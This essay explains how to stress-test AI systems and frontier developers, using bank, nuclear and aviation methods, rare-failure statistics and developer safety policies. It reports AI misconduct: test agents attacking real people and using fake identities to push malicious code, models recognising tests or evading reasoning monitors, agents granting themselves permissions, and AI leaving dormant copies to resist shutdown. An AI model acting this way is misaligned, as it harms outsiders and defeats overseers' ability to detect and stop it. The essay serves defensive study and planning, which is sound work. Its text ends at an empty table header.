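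In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test on 110 banks. Each had to devise a geopolitical shock that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2026) explains that past crises had typically lowered capital ratios in the affected banking sectors by 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year, so the required fall was somewhat larger than the typical one. The banks could not assume any new government support.

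Such a target needs an exact definition. Hurlin and colleagues adopt the ECB's figure, but their formula reduces the ratio by 3% instead of by three percentage points. A bank that starts at 15% would count as failing at 14.55% instead of the 12% the ECB meant, and much milder events would qualify as disasters.

*Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reported that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. American tariffs had shaken markets in April 2025, so they were an obvious choice when the ECB announced the exercise that December. Eleven weeks later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, as a trigger, though some may have chosen it in response to the news.

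Tariffs may have been a reasonable choice. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, which need not be the likeliest, and a bank that lends to exporters may be hurt more by tariffs than by a blockade. The weakness is relying on one recent kind of shock. A reverse test sets how bad the outcome must be, but people still have to think of the causes, and they tend to think of ones that were recently in the news. ECB Banking Supervision sensibly concluded that banks should consider several scenarios.

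It also found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. Those banks may be safer, or their models may underestimate the effect of shocks. An AI developer that cannot find any way for its product to cause serious harm should likewise consider whether its analysis underestimates the risk.

### Experts, near misses and missing defences

Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements, can supply causes that one tester would miss. The experts should write down their answers separately before they talk, because otherwise the most senior person's opinion tends to spread. The organiser can also include questions with known answers, to see whose estimates deserve more weight. The probabilities will remain rough for unprecedented AI failures, but disagreements between the experts can reveal things worth testing. For example, an engineer might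 expect the hospital to notice a bad update within an hour, while a radiologist expects it to take a month.

Near misses are another source of scenarios, because most of the chain of events has already happened. Suppose a radiologist looking for another patient's file spots, by chance, an urgent scan among the routine ones. The tester can assume the radiologist never saw it and work out how long the error would have gone unnoticed. Organisations often conclude from a near miss that the system worked. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they knew of weaknesses in the bank's risk management but kept rating its management satisfactory, partly because profits were good and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses.

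A tester can also assume that defences fail, as the nuclear regulators did. But this method covers only existing defences, so it will not reveal that the hospital never had a way to notice wrong rankings. To find that gap, the tester needs a reverse test or an observant radiologist.

### What makes an AI scenario useful

ECB Banking Supervision's criticisms of the weaker submissions are a good guide to what a scenario needs. Some banks' projected losses had no clear connection to their most vulnerable loans. Others counted on rescue measures that would be hard to carry out in a crisis, such as raising capital in a bad market. Many planned the same measures, with 40% intending to sell loans or other assets, which is difficult when everyone else is selling.

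A useful AI scenario therefore specifies a mechanism, a decision that someone must take, a measurable outcome and a repair. "AI causes chaos in hospitals" has none of these. The wrong-ranking scenario can have all four:

| Element | At the hospital | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | An update makes the agent mark some urgent scans as routine | The tester can check which defences would catch the fault |
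| Decision | With three radiologists on duty and two misplaced scans found, a manager must decide whether to switch the agent off | The test covers judgement and authority as well as equipment |
| Measurable outcome | How many urgent scans wait more than four hours, and the longest wait | Nobody can declare success afterwards whatever happened |
| Repair | A fourth radiologist on call, and daily checks on a sample of "routine" scans | A bad result leads to a specific change |

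The manager's decision is difficult because switching off the faulty agent could make more urgent scans late than leaving it on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of the day's 500 scans are urgent and arrive evenly through the day. If the manager switches the agent off at eight in the morning, the three radiologists fall behind, and the 20 urgent patients who arrive after two in the afternoon wait more than four hours. If the agent stays on and misplaces one urgent scan in ten, only five are late. But a misplaced scan might wait for days, whereas patients wait less than seven hours with the agent off, so the outcome has to include the longest wait as well as the number of late scans. The manager also doesn't know how many scans the agent is misplacing. Writing the scenario in this much detail exposes a problem that the hospital could solve before any test, by agreeing when to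 switch the agent off and whom to call in.

### Do invented scenarios reveal only their authors' imagination?

Invented scenarios may reveal more about their authors than about the world, as when the banks thought mainly of tariffs and the British planners rehearsed for influenza. That is a good reason to distrust a pass, which shows only that the organisation can cope with events somebody thought of. A failure still matters even if the scenario is far-fetched, because it exposes a real weakness, such as three radiologists being unable to read the scans in time when the hospital loses its agent.

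Testers can also rely less on one person's imagination. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko spread scenarios across the whole range of possible shocks to reduce the danger of "blind spots". Breuer and colleagues' search has the same advantage. Where there are no numbers to search, a tester can ask people with different jobs to write scenarios separately, and refuse to drop one merely because it has no precedent. According to *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a scenario, unlike a forecast, rests on plausible assumptions about the future and need not extrapolate from the past.

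None of these methods can find a shock that nobody has put on the list. The best protection against such a shock is the all-hazards approach, which favours repairs that would help whatever the cause, such as having a fourth radiologist on call.

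## Testing an AI system for rare failures

A test on a thousand old scans would immediately expose a fault that made the hospital's agent misplace one urgent scan in ten, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that made the agent mishandle one scan in a million. A hospital with 500 scans a day would encounter the rarer fault about once in five and a half years, but a thousand such hospitals would together encounter it every other day. At the same rate, a general-purpose model with a billion uses a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

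### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a thousand. Establishing a bound of one in ten million takes 30 million clean trials, and a model used a billion times a day could still fail 100 times daily. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 47 million trials to reach one in ten million.

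Running 30 million trials of a ten-minute task would take one agent 570 years, or about seven months with a thousand copies at once.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange. A rare failure may come from an unusual request, or from chance when the request is ordinary. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time.

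Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how chance affects whether a language model gives a harmful answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been through safety training. They took one answer per request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 with it on. An automatic judge picked out the harmful answers.

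| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, randomness off | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put about 63% of requests in that column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge made such mistakes less often, but anyone looking for one-in-a-million failures needs either a judge that wrongly flags answers less often than the model fails, or people to check the answers it flags.

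### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials. The tester builds an altered version of the model that fails more often, samples k answers from it, and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures x

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. Language models assign a probability to every word they produce, so a tester with access to both models can calculate the weights.

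Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered one fails once in ten, with every kind of failure made 1,000 times as likely. The tester finds about 50 failures in 500 answers from the altered model. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

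The method is unreliable if the alteration makes only some failures more common. Suppose the model fails in two equally likely ways and the alteration increases only one of them. In about 97.5% of tests, the other never appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining tests, it appears with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 20 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will probably get a falsely reassuring estimate.

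Angell and colleagues weakened their models' tendency to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could let the original finish answers that the altered one had begun. Their estimates generally matched the brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the brute-force counts used only 10,000 answers per request, so they could not confirm the estimates for much rarer failures.

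Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a method for estimating the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They retrained the model to make a chosen event more likely, and used events whose true probability they could establish independently. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the typical margin of error was still a factor of about 16. If a model actually failed ten times a day, an estimate within that margin could be anywhere from less than one failure a day to 160. The two models tested were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

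Other methods don't need an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and repeatedly shift computing to unfinished answers that seem likely to fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, and a few hundred trials can estimate the probability of each stage.

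Even a precise estimate for one request may reveal little about another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), whose method needs no access to a model's inner workings, also found that its estimates depended strongly on the assumed distribution of prompts. A supplier that gives the hospital a failure rate should therefore have to say whose scans it used to estimate that rate.

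### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for the most probable chain of events that ends in failure. This shows engineers how the failure happens, which a failure rate doesn't. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

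A second program plays against the system under test. At each step it chooses the disturbances, such as a pilot's turn or change of height, and it learns from a score with three parts:

- At every step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely moves cost more.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a bonus.
- If not, it loses points in proportion to how far apart the aircraft stayed, which steers it towards closer misses.

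Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely route to failure gets the best score. At the hospital, a supplier outage with a chance of one in 1,000 might make urgent scans late. Three ordinary problems on the same day, each with an independent chance of one in five, might also make them late. The combination has a chance of one in 125, so the search would report it first. Adaptive stress testing is a kind of reverse stress test because it starts with a specified failure and looks for the most plausible way to reach it.

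Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the encounters, usually through a combination of causes. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In a separate set of three-aircraft encounters, the search found cases in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers knew of the problem and were working on it.

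The search can also compare two versions of a system. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only its predecessor did. An AI developer could use such a comparison to look for faults that an update has introduced.

When the search finds nothing, there may be no route to failure, or the search may have missed one. Its estimates of likelihood also depend on the simulator, in which pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and never heard the early warnings that real pilots get. Lee and colleagues judged some of the sudden manoeuvres it found to be even rarer than their model implied. For an AI agent, the harder requirement may be measuring how close it came to failure. The hospital can count the minutes by which a scan beat its deadline, but there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent came to deceiving someone.

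### Forecasting from the worst results so far

Testers can also measure how close each trial came to failure and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, begin with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They then plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, suggests that the points should fall roughly on a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

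In this invented example, every tenfold increase in queries adds 0.6 to the highest score. The tester has run 1,000 queries, and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Probability that the worst query causes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 7% |
| 100,000 | −0.4 | 22% |

Jones and colleagues tried this with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their untuned versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. For most of these forecasts, they measured the probability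 that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller trial that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the test contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the second assumption can fail even when the first holds. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real uses will contain about a hundred, and a line fitted to the common prompts cannot predict those failures. In tests of eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast for every model underestimated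 the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

Their remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. In an early attempt without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%, because a model that fails more can be easier to predict. They then blocked changes that would improve the forecast by raising the risk. The language models had at most eight billion parameters. A model trained to score well on a risk measure may also do so without becoming safer. A simpler precaution for most testers is to deliberately add unusual kinds of input and treat the forecast as covering only the kinds they included.

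Nobody can safely cause a real loss of control, even once, to test for it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and stopping it is very costly or impossible. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it by scoring 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the scores and compared the product with failure rates in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84 across models, but only 0.57 across combinations of model and scenario, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. The score may help to rank models, at least for failures in simulation.

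### Attacking the safety argument

All these methods start with a failure that someone has defined, whereas an alignment stress test starts with the argument that the model is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, in which testers pick a property that the argument depends on and search for a counterexample. Despite the name, this is closer to red teaming, because it doesn't require a scenario.

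Suppose the hospital's supplier argues that its agent is safe because it ranks scans on medical grounds alone. The testers might submit the same scan twice, with a different referring clinic on the form each time. If the ranking changes, the argument fails as it stands, even if the agent did well on a thousand old scans. If the ranking stays the same, the testers try a different test.

For tests of misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend giving the testers advantages over real attackers, who might put in much more effort. For example, the testers could know exactly how the safeguards work, or attack weakened versions of them. The testers should also not be the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same weaknesses again.

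A search that finds no counterexample seldom establishes the argument. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the testers choose their attempts instead of drawing them at random from ordinary use. A developer could partly judge how good the search is by planting flaws in a copy of the model and counting how many the testers find. But a team that finds nine out of ten planted flaws may still miss a natural one, because natural flaws, unlike planted ones, aren't designed to be found.

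### When the test does the damage

Weakening the safeguards makes a test more informative and more dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. The models had internet access and ran without the developers' safety filters against cyber misuse, both common practice in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

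Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The failure was common enough under those conditions that a few dozen trials revealed it. The 3/n rule requires independent runs, but these were not independent because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, though agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

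Other testers had similar accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. Google confirmed a similar case, which involved three companies according to The Indian Express.

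The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 also began during a safety test. Staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could run the cooling pumps for the minute or so before the diesel generators took over. They disabled safety systems and went ahead with the reactor far below the planned power, where its design made it unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods caused a power surge. The plant had good reason to run the test, but staff ran it on a live reactor and relied on a shutdown system that was itself dangerously flawed.

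AISI made a similar but less dramatic mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness weakens every method that relies on observing the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Thirty million clean trials give only as much evidence as three million, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in ten million to one in a million. The testers cannot make this correction because they don't know how many tests the model recognised.

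The problem appears to be growing. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The remedy would be to make clear to models what is real.

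AISI replayed its own incident and published the results on 23 October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 did not attack less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the explanation that the model thought it was playing a game, unless it didn't believe what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from the attack rate alone whether they have become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

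Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic. The easiest way is to connect the model to real systems, but this also means the test can harm outsiders. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also building network controls that should keep its tests realistic while limiting what a model can reach, and monitoring that can block an unauthorised action during the run.

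## Testing a frontier AI developer

Three days passed before anyone noticed that AISI's test agents had begun attacking real people and organisations. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour. Both times depended on what the organisation monitored, who was on duty and who had the authority to stop the tests. A stress test of a frontier developer measures the same things. It tests the company itself, to find out whether its people would notice a disaster, make an unwelcome decision and carry it out in time.

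### Six scenarios

Each scenario in the table forces the company to give up money, time or a product before it knows how serious the problem is.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | An employee copies the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to an outside server | Whether to disconnect the data centre, which also cuts off customers | Time to detection, and the share of the weights copied by then |
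| An internal agent acts outside its instructions | An agent that writes the company's code gives itself extra permissions | Whether to stop one agent or all of them, when staff rely on them | Time from the first unauthorised action to shutdown, and the systems reached |
| Large-scale misuse after release | Criminals find a way round the safeguards | Whether to block suspect accounts or withdraw the model from everyone | Time to detection and withdrawal, and the harm possible in between |
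| A capability jump | A model in training turns out to be much better at hacking than its safeguards allow for | Whether to pause work until the safeguards catch up | Hours the model runs under the old safeguards |
| An unwelcome safety finding | Two weeks before a launch, a tester finds signs that the model deceives users | Whether to postpone the launch | Time for the finding to reach someone who can stop the launch, and whether it arrives intact |
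| Loss of money, computing power or key staff | An investor withdraws, a data centre burns down or the security team resigns | What to cut first | How long monitoring and incident response stay at full strength |

### Thieves, insiders and agents

A developer can't get stolen weights back, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, so the developer has to interrupt the copying. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill two terabytes. Copying them would take about four and a half hours over an outgoing connection of one gigabit per second, and about 44 hours over a connection a tenth as fast. If the security team needs six hours to notice, the thief gets all the weights over the faster connection and about 14% over the slower one. Limiting the speed of outgoing data can therefore help as much as detecting the theft sooner.

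The thief in the test should be a capable insider, because that is the threat developers promise the least protection against. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for catastrophic risks from May 2025, set a security standard against most attackers, including criminal gangs. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. A stress test, like the nuclear ones, examines threats beyond the design standard. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer whose AI can automate AI research guard against even malicious employees with the highest level of access, but Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone.

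Two events in October 2026 came close to this scenario. In the first, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. In the second, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for security research, which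 Cathedral denies.

The two events give testers realistic starting points, though neither is evidence that weights are easy to steal. A test can start with an attacker who is already reading the company's messages, or with an employee already in the building, and measure how hard it is to get from there to the weights.

An internal AI agent is also an insider, with access that the company gave it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from cases in which the AI works against its operators. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which are preset automatic stops like a stock exchange's trading halts. For an AI that works against its operators, he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, because the AI may adapt to each one. It may also leave dormant copies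 of itself, so people must remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. The paper concerns far larger catastrophes than one company's misbehaving agent, but dormant copies are a risk at any scale, so the test should include the restart as well as the stop.

Staff also have to agree when to stop an agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It advised developers to define who alerts whom, and to train for it regularly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, incidents in real use are isolated. The signs of level 4 include concealment and measurable harm. The levels are meant for monitoring AI in general, but a developer could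 adapt them. For example, it could decide in advance to stop a single agent at level 2 and every agent at level 4. The test would then show whether staff recognise the level while the evidence is still ambiguous.

### Misuse: taking the safeguards away one at a time

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days blocking accounts and working out the extent of the attack. It is hard to judge whether ten days was fast enough without a target set beforehand. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to argue that its monitors will catch malicious users "within an acceptable time frame", which a stress test would define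 in hours.

The nuclear method of assuming that defences fail can supply such numbers. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards against misuse: checks on who gets access, filters that block harmful requests and answers immediately, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the other three. Suppose a criminal group wants the model to write attack code. All the figures are invented:

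- With access checks, the group can send 100 harmful requests an hour. Without them, it opens more accounts and sends 1,000.
- The filters stop 99% of the harmful answers.
- Monitoring detects the group after an hour. Without it, the company finds out after 24 hours, when a victim complains.
- The response team blocks the group an hour after detection. Without the team, this takes 12 hours, because nobody on duty has the authority.

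The number of harmful answers the group obtains is then

harmful answers = requests per hour × share that pass the filters × (hours to detection + hours to withdraw access)

| Safeguards removed | Time to detection | Time to withdraw access | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 |
| Access checks | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 |
| Access checks and filters | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2,000 |
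| Access checks, filters and monitoring | 24 hours | 1 hour | 25,000 |
| All four | 24 hours | 12 hours | 36,000 |

The cliff edge comes when the filters fail. If the company has decided that it can tolerate 500 harmful answers, it then has half an hour to detect and block the group, but it needs two hours. It could hire a faster team, but it might be cheaper to add an automatic limit that cuts every new account to a tenth of its usual requests as soon as the filters fail. This would reduce the total to 200 harmful answers.

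Testers should also remove the safeguards in other combinations. Losing only the filters leads to 200 harmful answers, losing only the monitoring leads to 25, and losing both leads to 2,500. Both could easily fail together through a common-cause failure, in which several defences fail at once for the same reason. In its plans, Anthropic suggested using its own language models for the monitoring, and a trick that fools a filter may also fool a monitor built on a similar model.

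Counting answers makes sense for attack code, where more answers mean more victims. For instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, a single answer may be too many. By that standard, this company would fail even with all four safeguards working. The better measure for such instructions is the chance that at least one complete answer gets out.

The company can run the test without putting the public at risk. Its own staff play the criminals using test accounts, and engineers switch off the safeguards for those accounts only. The monitoring and response teams work as usual and do not know the date of the test.

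### Stopping work that is going well

In the capability-jump scenario, the danger comes from the company's own technical success rather than from someone misusing its model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first rules for catastrophic risks, from December 2023, included an imaginary case in which staff forecast that a model would reach a "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. The advance warning left time to agree on safeguards and have outsiders check them.

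When something similar happened in August 2026, OpenAI had days to respond. After testing Astra, a model then in development, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber ability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before it published the announcement. It introduced stricter controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI responded quickly, but a stress test would also measure how many copies of the model had been running, and with what access, before the last of them came under the new controls.

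A finding that threatens a launch is harder to act on, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a safety advisory group appointed by the company's leadership made recommendations, the leadership made the decisions, and the board could overrule them. A pause was treated as a last resort. A test would follow one awkward result through a chain like this. If a tester reports that the model misled users in 3 of 200 trials, but the summary that reaches the chief executive mentions "minor honesty issues", the company has failed the test even before the leadership makes a decision.

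The board could plant a finding that only a few people know is invented, and reveal the truth before anyone moves the launch date. This would show how people behave when they think real money is at stake, but staff may resent the deception and doubt the next genuine warning. If the company announces the drill, it avoids that problem but learns less. An announced drill is probably the better first step, since it would be enough to show many companies that nobody knows who can stop a launch.

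Shortages make the same decisions harder. Suppose customers use half of a developer's computing power, training uses 40% and safety monitoring uses 10%. If a fire destroys 40% of the capacity, the company can keep everything else running by stopping training. If the fire destroys 45%, the company must also either turn away some customers, who provide its revenue, or switch off half its safety monitoring.

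A developer can lose its staff even faster than its machines. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within a week, so nobody found out who would have kept the safeguards running if they had left.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's 2023 framework already contained something close to a stress test of the company. It said the safety advisory group would call for "safety drills", and recommended at least one a year, so that staff could practise responding to fast-moving emergencies and to "the pressures of our business or our culture".

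The governance and accountability sections of the April 2025 version do not mention drills. They provide for outside testing of safeguards if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available. This testing covers filters and monitors but not the people who must act when these fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes an incident response plan with procedures for judging an incident's severity, containing it and finding its cause, but it does not mention drills either.

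Anthropic's record is similar. It promised in version 2.2 of its policy to run exercises for three situations: pausing training when a model reaches a danger threshold, responding to a security incident involving the weights, and dealing with severe weaknesses in a released model. These correspond to three of the six scenarios above. The governance section of the July 2026 version no longer lists them.

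Neither company appears to have published the results of a drill. Both may still run drills, as many companies rehearse for emergencies without announcing it. But outsiders cannot tell whether any drills took place or what went wrong in them.

The loss of detail is part of a wider pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published rules of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would score badly.

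Anthropic has since rewritten its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Since February 2026, its commitments have been weaker and have depended on what its competitors do. It will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. If it is confident that the other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the whole industry, further commitments are meant to keep it in line with them too. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but pointed out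 that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

### Can a company stop?

On 30 November 2026, nine months after that rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model. It had put off pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

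The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

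This is good evidence that a company can slow down when its leaders want to, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a crisis. Anthropic chose the moment, set the standard and decided how long to wait. Its existing models stayed on sale, so no customer lost service and the income continued. Withdrawing a product that people are paying for would be much harder.

Two earlier pauses are better evidence because events forced them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July 2026, one of which was the AISI test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its own models caused trouble. So both companies can stop training at short notice, but neither had to withdraw a product from customers, which the misuse scenario may require.

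Such delays do not necessarily make the world safer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the November delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules apply to frontier developers or soon will. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it close to the Californian law, and it was due to take effect in January 2027.

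| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
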